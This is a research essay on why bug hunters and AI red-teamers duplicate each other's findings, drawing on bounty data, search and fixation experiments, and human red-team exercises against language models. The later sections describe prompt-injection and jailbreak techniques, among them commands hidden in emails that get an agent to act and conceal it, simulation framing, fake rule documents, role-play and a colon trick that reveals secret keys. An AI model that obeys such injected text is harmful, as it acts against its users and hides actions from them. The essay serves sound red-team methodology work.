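Torvalds's remedy, an open list, follows less directly. A hunter who finds her bug already on the list can decide not to report it, which saves the maintainers work, but she has already done the searching. Coverage improves only if she reads the list first and then points her tool at something else. An open list would also do little for reporters who don't check it, and some had already ignored public information. Maintainers often replied to reports by linking to a public discussion, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, a significant part of reports concern bugs that developers have already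 fixed.

As a compromise, the kernel's developers require reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as public, but forbid them to publish the code that triggers it. The same page describes AI-assisted review as an efficient way to find bugs in "rarely explored areas". The tools that send the list so many duplicates may therefore also be reaching code that nobody had examined before, which a count of duplicates would not show.

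Developers on other projects report similar experiences. Lang (2026), a developer at the software company Red Hat, describes in the email *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* several independent groups using language models reporting the same flaw during its embargo, when those who know of it keep it quiet while developers prepare a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, replied in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs are now reported more than once. That is more than twice the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues calculated, though it is one developer's impression and Samba may differ from browsers in other ways.

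Bagnall also mentioned that the invalid reports, so far, are all invalid "in their own ways". If people were sharing reports, or if the tools gave everyone the same output, the mistaken reports should repeat too. When reporters agree on real bugs but make different mistakes, it is more likely that each of them found something that was easy for such tools to find. Counting the repeats among invalid reports would be an easy way to check this on a larger scale.

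That same month, two parties found the same serious Linux flaw in parallel, which led to its early disclosure, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. One of the finders said no AI was used.

### What a duplicate count leaves out

Two reports of the same flaw may come from a single discovery. CERT/CC has seen bug hunters share a flaw before reporting it, so that several people can report it and perhaps collect a larger total payment. It also advises developers to check whether a second report is the first one reaching them by another route.

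Names in a database can mislead in the same way. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Chromium alone, found that some outside hunters report flaws privately to Google staff, who then enter them under their own names. Staff also copy in reports from other companies' bounty programs. Unless a researcher traces each report to its real author, one discovery can look like two, or an outsider's find can look like an insider's. Sivagnanam and colleagues identified the real author of 98% of the valid outside reports.

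The number of duplicate reports also depends on how quickly the developer repairs flaws. Suppose an open flaw has a 0.1% chance of a second report each day. The chance of a duplicate is about 8% if the developer takes 80 days to repair the flaw, and about 1% if she takes 12. A company that falls behind on repairs will therefore see more duplicates even if its hunters search as before.

Payment affects where hunters look. Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, which rewards speed. For example, if an easy flaw takes two hours to find and pays $500, with an even chance that someone else reports it first, it is worth $125 an hour on average. If a harder flaw takes 40 hours and pays $4,000, with a one-in-ten chance of being too late, it is worth $90 an hour. A hunter who wants to earn the most will look for the easy flaws, even though about half of her reports will be duplicates.

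The same rule can also hide overlap, because a hunter who suspects that others have already found a flaw may not report it. The number of duplicates can therefore overstate independent rediscovery by including shared reports, and understate it by missing unreported discoveries.

### Telling tools, rewards and copying apart

Each possible cause of overlap should leave its own pattern, which an organiser could look for if she had the right records.

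| Main cause | Where duplicates should be most common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Common tools | Among testers who use the same tool, whatever they are paid for | Giving testers different tools |
| Common rewards | In the best-paid kinds of flaw, whatever tool testers use | Changing what earns a reward |
| Copying | Among testers in contact, after the first finding, often with the same wording or mistakes | Hiding findings |
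| Easy flaws | Among all testers, whatever their tools, pay and contacts | Repairing the easy flaws |

To compare these patterns, a researcher would need to know which tool each tester used, including the version of any AI model and the instructions it received. She would also need the reward on offer at the time, a log of which findings by other people the tester had seen, and the dates of discovery and reporting. A tester who finds a flaw in March and reports it in May can appear to have copied someone else's report even though she found the flaw first. A record of areas searched without success would also help, since two testers who search the same code and find nothing leave no duplicate reports.

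Suppose testers who have no contact and receive the same pay have 30% of their findings in common when they use the same AI tool, and 10% when they use different ones. The tool would seem to explain most of the 30% overlap, and easy flaws or common rewards the rest. The comparison is much stronger if the organiser assigns the tools at random, because people who choose the same tool may also have similar training and interests.

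Existing records could answer part of the question. Chromium's database shows the date of each report and often the size of the reward, so researchers could check whether duplicates moved to different kinds of flaw after Google changed its payments. Sivagnanam and colleagues also separated flaws that Google's staff found by hand from those its automated tools found. If outside hunters duplicate the automated finds far more often than the manual ones, shared tools are a likely cause. A surge of same-day duplicates on the Linux list in the week after a model's release would also suggest shared tools.

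Copying is the hardest cause of duplicate findings to detect in public records, because nobody logs what bug hunters tell each other in private. A red-team organiser can log such conversations from the first day if testers work and talk only on a system she runs.

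## Whether seeing a finding stops people looking elsewhere

Experimenters can avoid guessing who copied whom by controlling what each searcher sees. They have done this with programmers in a contest, players hunting for hidden gems, and students inventing toys and creatures. Most of these people searched more narrowly after seeing someone else's result, but for different reasons. Changing the rewards will probably move a tester who stays near a known failure for the reward, but it may not move one who can't think of anything else to try.

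### A contest with open and closed code

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) randomly divided 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest website, into three groups of similar skill. Each group had two weeks to write a program for Harvard Medical School to identify the gene segments that made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. A computer scored every submission for speed and accuracy, and participants could see the scores in their own group.

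In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code. In the open group, every submission immediately appeared on a list where anyone in the group could read the code. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

To measure how widely people searched, three experts identified ten techniques that the programs used, such as calculating statistics in advance. Programs that used the same combination of techniques counted as one approach.

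| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group and produced a much better program. Thirty of its 33 active members read other people's code, looking at an average of 34 programs each. Their scores mostly climbed together, close behind the leader's, while scores in the closed group rose and fell with no common pattern. The open group's median score was slightly lower than the closed group's, so the gain was all in its upper half.

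People in the open group also did less work. Only 14% of those assigned to it submitted anything, compared with 19% in the closed group. Those who took part reported working 10 hours and submitted 3.9 programs each, compared with 14 hours and 6.9 programs in the closed group.

The prize rules may have contributed. Both groups competed for $1,000 a week. All of the closed group's money went to the people who wrote the five best programs, while half of the open group's went to people whose code the winners said they had used. This resembles splitting a bounty among everyone whose entries led to a failure. The winners neither gained nor lost by giving credit accurately, but effort was still lower in the open group.

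The fall in approaches is harder to interpret as narrowing because the two groups didn't put in equal effort. If those who reported their hours were typical, the open group spent only about half as many hours in total as the closed group. The open group also tried more approaches for each program submitted. Boudreau and Lakhani accept that lower effort probably explains some of the fall and that they can't entirely rule it out as the cause.

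The spread of submissions across approaches is better evidence of narrowing. Boudreau and Lakhani's concentration figures imply that two programs picked at random from the open group used the same approach about 14% of the time, compared with 10% in the closed group. Submitting fewer programs doesn't by itself raise that chance. Another check would be to repeatedly draw 99 of the closed group's programs at random and count the approaches in each draw.

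The researchers also ranked every approach by the best score anyone achieved with it. All the open group's programs used approaches from the top half, so sharing may have steered people away from poor approaches. But the ranking is partly circular, because an approach could also rank highly if the open group spent two weeks improving programs that used it.

Boudreau and Lakhani ran only one group of each kind, because they wanted groups large enough to show how many people would choose to take part. One brilliant early program that everyone else improved could therefore account for much of the open group's lead. They warn that its better result is "not a generalizable finding", and that on a problem with many decent but inferior solutions, openness could lock a group into one of them. They are more confident that openness involves a trade-off, increasing reuse but reducing effort and independent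 search.

A red team has more reason to worry about abandoned approaches than the contest's result suggests. Harvard needed only one good program, so it lost nothing when people abandoned approaches that led to worse programs, whereas a red team needs to find every different failure, including those that only a clumsy attack exposes. The contest is a better guide for an organiser who wants a single very strong attack, perhaps to learn whether any prompt can get past all of a system's filters.

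Still, a 30% loss of approaches could mean a smaller or larger loss of failures found. Many programs in the closed group scored poorly, and an attack that never works finds no failures. If the abandoned approaches were mostly useless, the loss of failures could be much smaller than 30%. It could be larger if each abandoned approach reached several failures that no other approach could.

The third group is a small trial of staged sharing. It tried almost as many approaches as the closed group, its best score was roughly midway between those of the other two groups, and its median was the highest. That is encouraging, but each arrangement had only one group, so the high median could easily be luck.

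### When a decent option is already known

Openness in the TopCoder contest changed what people knew, what they could copy and how they earned money, all at once. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues isolated the change in knowledge in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024, revised 2025), which examines what happens when a group learns the value of just one option before it starts to search. The title refers to the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

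Suppose five players can choose among five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 50% chance of being worth nothing, a 30% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. Players choose in turn and see earlier choices, but they learn the values only at the end of the round. If several choose the same project, each receives its full value.

If the players know nothing about the projects at the start, all five look equally good, with an average value of 3.8. They lose nothing by spreading out and learn more for the second round, so they try all five. The chance that at least one is worth 10 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In the second round everyone moves to the best project any of them found, which is worth 8.5 on average, so each player earns about 12.3 in total.

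Now suppose the players learn at the start that one project is worth 6. A player who chooses it in both rounds gets 12. If she tries an unknown project in the first round instead, she gives up an average of 2.2 (6 − 3.8). She has a one-in-five chance of finding a project worth 10, which would earn her an extra 4 in the second round. Her average gain is therefore 0.8, which is less than the 2.2 she gives up. So every player chooses the known project, and nobody finds one worth 10.

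Her exploration would have been worthwhile for the group. All five players could have moved to the better project in the second round, so her search would have gained them a combined 4.0 on average, against a loss of 2.2. But she would have borne the whole loss and received only a fifth of the gain.

The formulas that Hoelzemann and colleagues derive give these results for the example:

| What players learn at the start | Average earnings per player | Chance that somebody finds a project worth 10 |
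|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.3 | 67% |
| One project is worth 0 | 11.8 | 59% |
| One project is worth 6 | 12.0 | 0% |
| One project is worth 10 | 20.0 | 100% |

Comparing 67% with zero slightly exaggerates the harm. Once players know one project is worth 6, only four others could be worth 10, so even a group that tried all four would succeed 59% of the time.

Unlike in an informational cascade, everybody here has the same accurate information, yet that information still stops the search.

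Knowing about a project lowers players' earnings only if the project's value is in a middle range, about 4.4 to 6.2 with these probabilities. If it were worth less, players would start to explore. If it were worth more, they would earn more by staying with it than they would have earned knowing nothing, although they would still never find a 10.

If every project worth something is a distinct failure, an organiser who counts failures would see a much larger loss than the players do. When players know that one project is worth 6, the five projects contain three failures on average, including the known one. Players who all stay with that project have found one of the three, but earn only 2% less than if they had known nothing.

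### What players did in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people, most of them students, who played online through a laboratory in Vienna. Groups of five searched five mountains, each of which hid a diamond, a ruby or a topaz, in descending order of value. Each mountain had a 20% chance of hiding a diamond and a 20% chance of hiding a ruby. Everyone played 20 rounds, and at the start of some rounds the players learned what one mountain contained.

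Learning a ruby's location reduced the share of unknown mountains that a group explored by 39 percentage points. In rounds with at least one diamond, it lowered the chance that anyone found one by 56 percentage points. Group earnings fell by only about 5%. Learning a topaz's location had no significant effect on exploration, discovery or earnings.

In an earlier version of the paper, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2022) reported a similar experiment run from Toronto, in which revealing a middling project cut the group's chance of finding the best one by 48 percentage points. The effect has therefore appeared twice with different participants, although the same researchers designed both games. The model predicts that nobody will leave a known ruby, but some players in Vienna did, so some people evidently search even when it doesn't pay them to.

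Groups explored least when they knew where a diamond was. Their exploration fell by 81 percentage points, which was sensible because they had nothing better to find. A red team that did the same would be making a mistake, because other failures still exist after a severe one is on the shared list. The more impressive that failure is, the more likely testers may be to focus on it.

The results for topazes suggest that testers can share dead ends early without narrowing the search, but real dead ends are less certain. The identity of a topaz is never in doubt, whereas a tester who spends three hours on privacy questions without success may simply have lacked the right trick. If she did, and her colleagues treat her note as final, they will abandon an area that still contains failures. Recording what she tried would be safer than marking the area as empty.

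### How competition weakens the effect

In the games described so far, players who chose the same mountain each received its full value. The researchers also ran rounds in which only the first three players to choose a mountain earned anything from it, and others in which only the first player did.

The model predicts that limiting how many players can earn from the known project will push some of them to explore. In the numerical example, if only three of the five can earn from it, the other two will try something else, with a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) of finding a project worth 10. If only one can earn from it, the remaining four will try all the other projects.

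The players behaved similarly. With three rewards per mountain, revealing a ruby reduced the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, less than half the earlier drop. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 90 relevant rounds. When only the first player earned anything, revealing a ruby made no difference to how much the group explored or whether it found a diamond.

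This experimental result supports paying testers only for new failures, because a tester who earns nothing for repeating a listed attack is in much the same position as a player who reaches the ruby second.

But leaving a known option was easier in the game than it would be in a red-team exercise. Players could see which mountains others had taken in that round, and trying a different one required no new skill. Testers usually see what colleagues have reported but not what they are working on now, so two testers can leave the same crowded area and both move to the same new one.

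### Middling leads in the search for disease genes

Scientists looking for the genes behind a disease face a similar choice on a much larger scale. They have more than 19,000 candidates, each takes effort to test, and everyone can read what others have published.

Hoelzemann and colleagues contrast two inherited diseases with about the same number of publications. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Much of the later work concentrated on that gene, and researchers didn't find the real cause, a gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

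To see whether this pattern was common, the researchers used a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases. They grouped about 5,500 diseases by the best lead found by 2000. Diseases with a middling lead were about 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough by 2019 than those with only weak leads, according to the main results, though the abstract gives the gap as 16 points. Their breakthroughs also came about 1.7 years later.

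A disease might have only a middling lead because it has no strong gene to find, in which case scientists who stayed with the lead missed nothing. Two checks make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Among diseases for which scientists eventually found a strong gene, the discovery took longer if there was an early middling lead. And when the researchers followed diseases year by year, the number of new genes tested per paper fell by about 24% after the first middling discovery, with no sign of a decline beforehand.

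They also tried to separate cause from coincidence by looking at genes that humans share with mice. Scientists tend to study these genes first because the experiments are cheaper, so they are more likely to find a middling lead early if many of the shared genes linked to a disease are middling. By this method, an early middling lead reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points.

That estimate is probably too high. The method assumes that having many middling genes affects breakthroughs only through what scientists find early. But the shares of weak, middling and strong genes must add up to one, so a disease with more middling genes may have fewer strong ones to find. The year-by-year decline in exploration is more convincing evidence.

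Competition seemed to help here too. A middling lead reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points where few scientists worked on a disease, and had no significant effect where many did. However, the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the first.

The genetic evidence shows that experts with years to search can behave somewhat like students in a 50-minute game. It is less useful for predicting how much coverage a red team would lose. A breakthrough means finding one strong gene, so this measure, like the TopCoder scores, leaves out most of what coverage includes. After scientists found a strong gene, exploration of new genes fell by even more, about 35%. That may be reasonable for medicine, but a red team needs to keep searching after it finds its first serious failure.

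Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend delaying interim results unless there is strong evidence that a project is one of the best. That exception is hard to justify for an organiser who wants broad coverage, because the most impressive findings could draw testers away from other areas.

### When people try to be different and fail

Players who stayed with a ruby could have looked elsewhere but chose not to. Fixation is a harder problem for an organiser, because it can hold back even a tester who wants to look elsewhere.

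In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students and professional designers to invent things such as a spill-proof disposable cup, and showed some of them an example design first. According to *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993), those who saw an example tended to repeat its features, including unsuitable ones and ones the instructions told them to avoid. They also repeated its omissions. When the example of a measuring cup for blind people had no device to prevent overflow, their own designs tended to lack one too.

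The second tendency, copying omissions, would worry a red-team organiser more. When testers copy a feature, they produce duplicates that the organiser can see in the records. But if they copy an omission, such as never trying attacks in a second language, the records won't show the failures they missed.

Smith and colleagues tested whether examples would constrain people even when no practical problem limited their answers. They gave students 20 minutes to draw as many new creatures as they could for an imaginary planet. Half of the students first spent 90 seconds looking at three example creatures, all of which had four legs, two antennae and a tail. These students gave tails to 37% of their creatures on average, compared with 15% for students who had seen no examples. Both groups drew about three creatures per student, so counting the creatures would not have revealed this effect.

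In another experiment, the researchers told some students that such examples restrict creativity and asked them to make their creatures as different as possible. They told others to make creatures like the examples. The last column of the table averages the shares of creatures with antennae, a tail and four legs.

| What students saw and heard | Creatures with a tail | Average for the three features |
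|---|---|---|
| No examples | 16% | 16% |
| Examples, with no further advice | 34% | 25% |
| Examples, with a request to be different | 53% | 33% |
| Examples, with a request to be similar | 62% | 44% |

Asking students to be different didn't help. Those who were asked used the example features at least as often as those given no advice, and significantly more often than those who had seen no examples. With 20 students in each group, the results can't show that the request increased use of the features. Smith and colleagues conclude that people were remembering the examples unintentionally, since students who believed they were supposed to copy would have stopped when told not to.

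More thorough training may work better than a warning. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, gave 12 teams of master's students three of Jansson and Smith's design problems. Teams taught about fixation and its effects copied fewer features from the examples than teams that were not. The sample was small, but the result suggests that it is still worth preparing testers for what they are about to see.

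### Reading other people's ideas while writing your own

*Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes a 2011 experiment by Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith that tested something very like a shared log of findings, a condition missing from Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming experiments. Students at Texas A&M University had 20 minutes to type suggestions for improving the university. Some could read three other people's ideas in a chat window, while others worked alone and the researchers pooled their lists.

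The students who read each other's ideas collectively covered fewer categories. Nobody had to wait for a turn, so waiting can't explain the narrower coverage.

In the second experiment, each student had one partner, who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner posted between one and 20 common ideas about subjects such as transport or food. Students who saw more of these ideas covered fewer categories, and their own ideas were less original. But they didn't produce significantly fewer ideas, because they explored the categories they did cover in more depth.

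Red teamers might react similarly to a list full of role-play attacks. They could write as many attacks as before but find more variations on role play and neglect attacks hidden in documents or written in another language. Coverage would rise or fall depending on whether the variations have different causes, and the total number of attacks would not show which had happened.

Testers have an advantage over these students because they can see whether an attack works. The students got no such feedback when they listed a fourth idea about parking. When role play stops producing failures, a tester has a reason to try something else, but if it keeps working, the feedback will encourage the tester to continue. Testers may also earn money for finding something new. The students who drew creatures took part to meet a course requirement and had no such incentive, so we can't tell from their behaviour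 whether a reward would work where a request failed.

A break may help people think beyond the ideas they have seen. In Kohn and Smith's third experiment, some students saw common ideas during only the first half of the session. Those who then spent five minutes on an unrelated task produced 86% more ideas in the second half than those who carried on, and covered 57% more categories. The break made no difference to students who had not seen the common ideas, which suggests that it relieved fixation and not just tiredness.

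Other evidence on breaks is less encouraging. Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, also covers three experiments on the subject and reports mixed findings on breaks. When Smith and colleagues left a 23-minute gap between showing the examples and asking for ideas, the influence of the examples did not fall significantly. Their gap came before anyone had started the relevant task, whereas Kohn and Smith's students stopped halfway through. A break might help someone who is already stuck more than someone who has only read the examples, but neither experiment tested this directly.

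### Examples that widen the search

The three example creatures shared the features that students later copied. If people borrow from what they see, more varied examples should give them more to borrow.

Siangliulue, Arnold and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Collaborative Ideation at Scale*, tested this with people who wrote birthday messages for a firefighter about to turn 50. To measure variety, they took 52 messages from an earlier trial and repeatedly asked people which of two messages was more like a third. A computer used the answers to place the messages on a map, with similar ones close together. The variety of a set was the average distance between its members. Three messages that all joked about fire would score low, while a joke about fire, a message of thanks and a plain birthday wish would score higher.

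People who saw a varied set of examples wrote more varied messages than people who saw examples picked at random. Those who saw especially creative examples wrote more creative messages. Neither group's messages were both more varied and more creative.

This is an argument against showing red-team testers only the most successful attacks. A leaderboard might teach them to write better attacks without leading them to search new areas. Examples from different areas, with different underlying causes, would be more likely to make testers search more widely. The same applies to the sample attacks that organisers include in testers' instructions.

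The result compares varied examples with random ones, so it doesn't establish that varied examples are better than none. Siangliulue and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeing ideas from many categories led people to think across more categories. Their explanation is that each example brings related material to mind from memory, so examples from distant categories give people a wider range of starting points. The map also measures how dissimilar messages seem to readers. Two attacks can look unlike each other and still exploit the same weakness, so an organiser who chooses examples by appearance may offer less variety than she thinks.

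She can offer a varied selection only if the testers have already found varied failures. If everyone has shared results since the first hour and half the list is role play, she may have little else to choose from. If the testers worked separately at first, she would have more varied examples and could show each tester findings from areas they had not yet tried.

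## What AI red-team exercises with human testers show

Organisers of AI red-team exercises have collected hundreds of thousands of attacks from people trying to make language models misbehave. Many of these attacks are alike, but it is hard to tell whether testers copied each other, because none of the organisers discussed here reports randomly assigning which testers could see others' findings.

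The AI company Anthropic ran one of the first large exercises, in which 324 crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies out of its chatbots (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). In 2023, more than 2,800 people entered HackAPrompt, an online contest to make language models produce a set phrase or reveal a secret key (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023, *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*). The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had 464 participants (Dziemian and colleagues).

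| | Anthropic, 2022 | HackAPrompt, 2023 | Arena, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on record | 38,961 | About 602,000 | About 272,000 |
| What organisers showed testers | A short list of example topics | Scores on a live leaderboard | The AI agent's responses, with real-time feedback |
| What testers could see of each other's attacks | No means described | Teammates' prompts and discussion in a chat group | Not stated |
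| Known repetition | Some workers filled in templates | Some people entered the same text repeatedly | One person's trick worked in 21 scenarios |

HackAPrompt was the most open of the three. Competitors could form teams of up to four, and some built software for sharing prompts within their team. The organisers also held office hours in a chat group with more than 20,000 members. But Schulhoff and colleagues don't record who read what, and strong teams may have been more likely to build such software, so the contest can't show whether sharing helped.

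Organisers did use random assignment for other purposes. Ganguli and colleagues chose at random which model each crowdworker attacked. The Arena gave each participant a different set of false names for the models, so that a model's reputation wouldn't affect how many people attacked it. Similar software could presumably have shown other people's attacks to some participants and hidden them from the rest.

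### Most attacks come from a few people

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey it. The Arena had 41 such scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a command hidden in a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user didn't reveal it.

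Participants attacked 13 models over three weeks, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Of their roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, an average of about 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for the other 414 people. Anthropic's exercise was nearly as lopsided, with about 50 crowdworkers producing 80% of the attacks.

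A crowd like this may cover much less than its size suggests. Maillart and colleagues inferred from bug bounties that each person's habits of thought lead them to find only some flaws. If the same is true of prompt injection, 60 people making 80 attempts each should find more distinct failures than one person making 4,800.

Dziemian and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a small number of skilled participants. But the top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the successes. If these are the same 50 people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else, and they led because they made more attempts. They may still have been more skilled, for example if they chose harder targets.

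### Steady success without steady discovery

For every model in the Arena, the number of successful attacks rose almost linearly with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that even the most robust models remain vulnerable to sustained attack. This count includes reworded versions of earlier successes, so the rise doesn't show that participants were still finding new failures when the contest ended.

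Suppose a model has 100 distinct failures, 3% of attempts succeed, and each success exposes one of those failures at random. After 10,000 attempts, testers have had 300 successes and found about 95 of the failures. Another 10,000 attempts produce 300 more successes but only about five new failures. Total successes keep rising in a straight line even though few new failures remain to be found. If everyone had reused a single trick that worked 3% of the time, total successes would have risen at the same rate, but the testers would have found only one failure.

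The real lines bend in places. For several models, successes came faster at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had discovered an effective strategy and were reapplying it. For two models, sharp bends coincided with the discovery of templates that worked widely, so some of the later successes probably came from reuse. A researcher could plot the number of people using a template over time to learn whether one person or many reused it.

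The organisers also counted the scenarios in which each model failed at least once, which comes closer to measuring coverage. Excluding four trial scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13. However, the organisers had written these scenarios and specified the harmful action in each, so participants could find new ways to cause those harms but could not report harms the organisers hadn't thought of.

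### One trick in 21 scenarios

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that worked in different scenarios with only small changes in wording. They represented the meaning of each attack in a sample of 2,679 successful ones as a list of numbers, then linked attacks whose numbers were very similar. Five groups of linked attacks each covered at least three scenarios.

| What the attacks had in common | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | Participants |
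|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presented the exchange as a simulation | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Imitated a formal document with new rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Used formatting to make a command look important | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Gave the model an invented ethical setting | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Began with harmless text, then added a command | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

When one trick works in 21 of 41 scenarios, the models may share a weakness, participants may have imitated each other, or one person may have kept reusing the same attack. Here, one person submitted all 63 attacks, so the result isn't evidence that different testers converged. That person may have got the idea from somebody else, but the contest data can't show whether that happened.

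Reuse explains why the trick appears in so many scenarios, and it may have kept working because the models share a weakness. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the sampled attacks on every model, the 44 that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded only against weaker models seldom worked on the strongest. This supports the idea that some attacks exploit a weakness common to many models. For any one model, then, this participant's many entries probably amount to a single distinct failure.

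Imitation more plausibly explains the last group, to which nine people contributed. But Dziemian and colleagues concede that participants may have reached similar templates through "shared familiarity with known techniques", which requires no contact during the contest. The scenarios may also have made the attacks look alike. Some attacks in this group began like job applications, and people who hide a command in a job application will write similar text even if they have never met.

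The sample probably understates repetition because it contained at most nine successes for each combination of model and scenario. A participant who used one trick 200 times against the same target would appear in it no more than nine times.

The full data have the opposite problem. The organisers removed only exact copies for the same model and scenario, so a text that worked unchanged on all 13 models counted 13 times. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have made many attempts with a single strategy, but left these repeats in because they were unsure how to remove them.

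The mix of strategies gives a rough idea of whether participants converged on whatever worked best. The researchers used language models to help classify the attempts under 27 strategies, and the average attempt used four. The most common strategy, giving a plausible reason for the harmful action, appeared in about half of all attempts and succeeded 3.5% of the time. The most successful, inserting invented reasoning for the model to adopt, succeeded 4.3% of the time but appeared in only 5% of attempts.

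If everyone had copied the most successful attacks, that strategy should have been more popular. But participants may not have noticed such a small difference in success, and the choices of a few very active people dominate the figures.

Fewer than 1% of attempts switched languages or used text in a language other than English, and only 1.9% of these succeeded. Participants may have been right to neglect this approach, but the low success rate is weak evidence that it exposes few failures, because there were so few attempts and most were by people who may not have specialised in it.

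### What Anthropic's crowd missed

Ganguli and colleagues wanted variety, so they kept their instructions open-ended. They told crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", listed a few example topics and encouraged them to be creative. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so faster workers earned more per hour.

Some workers wrote templates for their attacks. One template asked for an insulting term for a given group of people that began with a given letter. With 50 groups and 26 letters, a worker could produce 1,300 attacks from that template alone.

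The crowdworkers missed at least one kind of attack that worked. Anthropic's own researchers, testing informally, found that a chatbot trained on human feedback would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malicious character. No such attack appears in the crowdworkers' data, although they made 7,871 attacks on models trained this way. Nor did anyone ask the models to write harmful code, even though their training data included code.

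As far as Ganguli and colleagues describe, the crowdworkers had no shared list of findings, so copying from one can't explain these gaps. The instructions, the pay and the workers' limited expertise are more likely causes. Working separately evidently didn't guarantee broad coverage. Sharing findings might have helped, but only if at least one worker had discovered role play.

Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in their instructions to testers, but they kept them less prescriptive to encourage creativity. They admit that they don't know how prescriptive the instructions should be.

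What the crowd found is also hard to judge. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was poor to fair. They labelled each conversation by topic, such as hate speech or violence, and often had to choose "Other". Topic labels are a poor guide to what caused a failure, since a single trick can produce both hate speech and advice on violence.

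In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues describe a similar problem with crowds in general. Crowds typically concentrated on risks that were easy to trigger, so more complex risks "may remain completely untested". Hand-picked experts explored different risks and examined them in more detail.

That observation draws on Anthropic's exercise and the 2023 DEF CON event, so it is only partly independent of the gaps that Ganguli and colleagues found. The experts also had fewer limits on their time, and some could attack versions of a model without its safeguards. Crowdworkers with the same advantages might have searched more widely too.

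### How scoring directed the HackAPrompt teams

The HackAPrompt competition had ten challenges. Competitors solved nine within the first few days, and nobody solved the tenth. After that, teams could still gain points by writing shorter prompts, which scored higher. They could also double their score on a challenge by solving it with ChatGPT, the hardest of the three models to attack.

These rules drew teams towards the same problems, because each team could work out where the points were without seeing anyone else's prompts. The winning team reported that its ranking would clearly depend on solving the ninth challenge with ChatGPT, so it concentrated on that. Across the contest, teams aimed most of their practice prompts at four of the ten challenges.

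Ideas may also have spread between teams. One team found that very long inputs stopped ChatGPT from adding unwanted words to its answer, and leaderboard scores then rose considerably. Schulhoff and colleagues suspect that this discovery also explains spikes in the length of practice prompts. Even if the leaderboard showed only scores, other teams would have known from a sudden jump that a better method existed and had reason to look for it.

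Several teams discovered that a single word followed by a colon would make a model reveal its secret key. Schulhoff and colleagues do not report whether those teams had been in contact, so the teams may have found the trick independently.

The practice prompts are anonymous, so researchers can't trace a trick from one person to the next. The final submissions link prompts to users, so a researcher could count how many users submitted each trick.

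Schulhoff and colleagues published their data without removing redundant entries, so an analyst would first have to remove the repeats. Each submission could contain answers to all ten challenges, and its score was the total, so a team that improved one answer had to resend its other answers to keep their points. This resubmission probably helps explain why 83% of the submitted prompts succeeded, compared with 8% of the practice prompts.

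### How DEF CON changed what counts as a flaw

CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the public exercises at DEF CON in 2023 and 2024. The 2023 exercise was designed to be widely accessible, and participants looked for single prompts that would produce unwanted responses from several models. The 2024 exercise focused on reporting flaws in one model, and McGregor and colleagues treated it as a trial of a formal disclosure procedure.

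In 2024, participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to make the model contradict its documentation. One such response was not enough, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. A report that meets this standard has to establish a pattern, so it is closer to a distinct failure than a single prompt that happened to work.

A team of judges evaluated every report by hand over the weekend. CSET explains what the judges accepted as a flaw but gives no rule for deciding whether a report was new. Without such a rule, two judges could disagree on whether a second participant had found a new flaw or another example of the first.

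All participants used the same software, Inspect, to send prompts to the model. CSET notes that such tools save tedious work but handle only certain types of input. Sharing a tool could therefore have narrowed the search.

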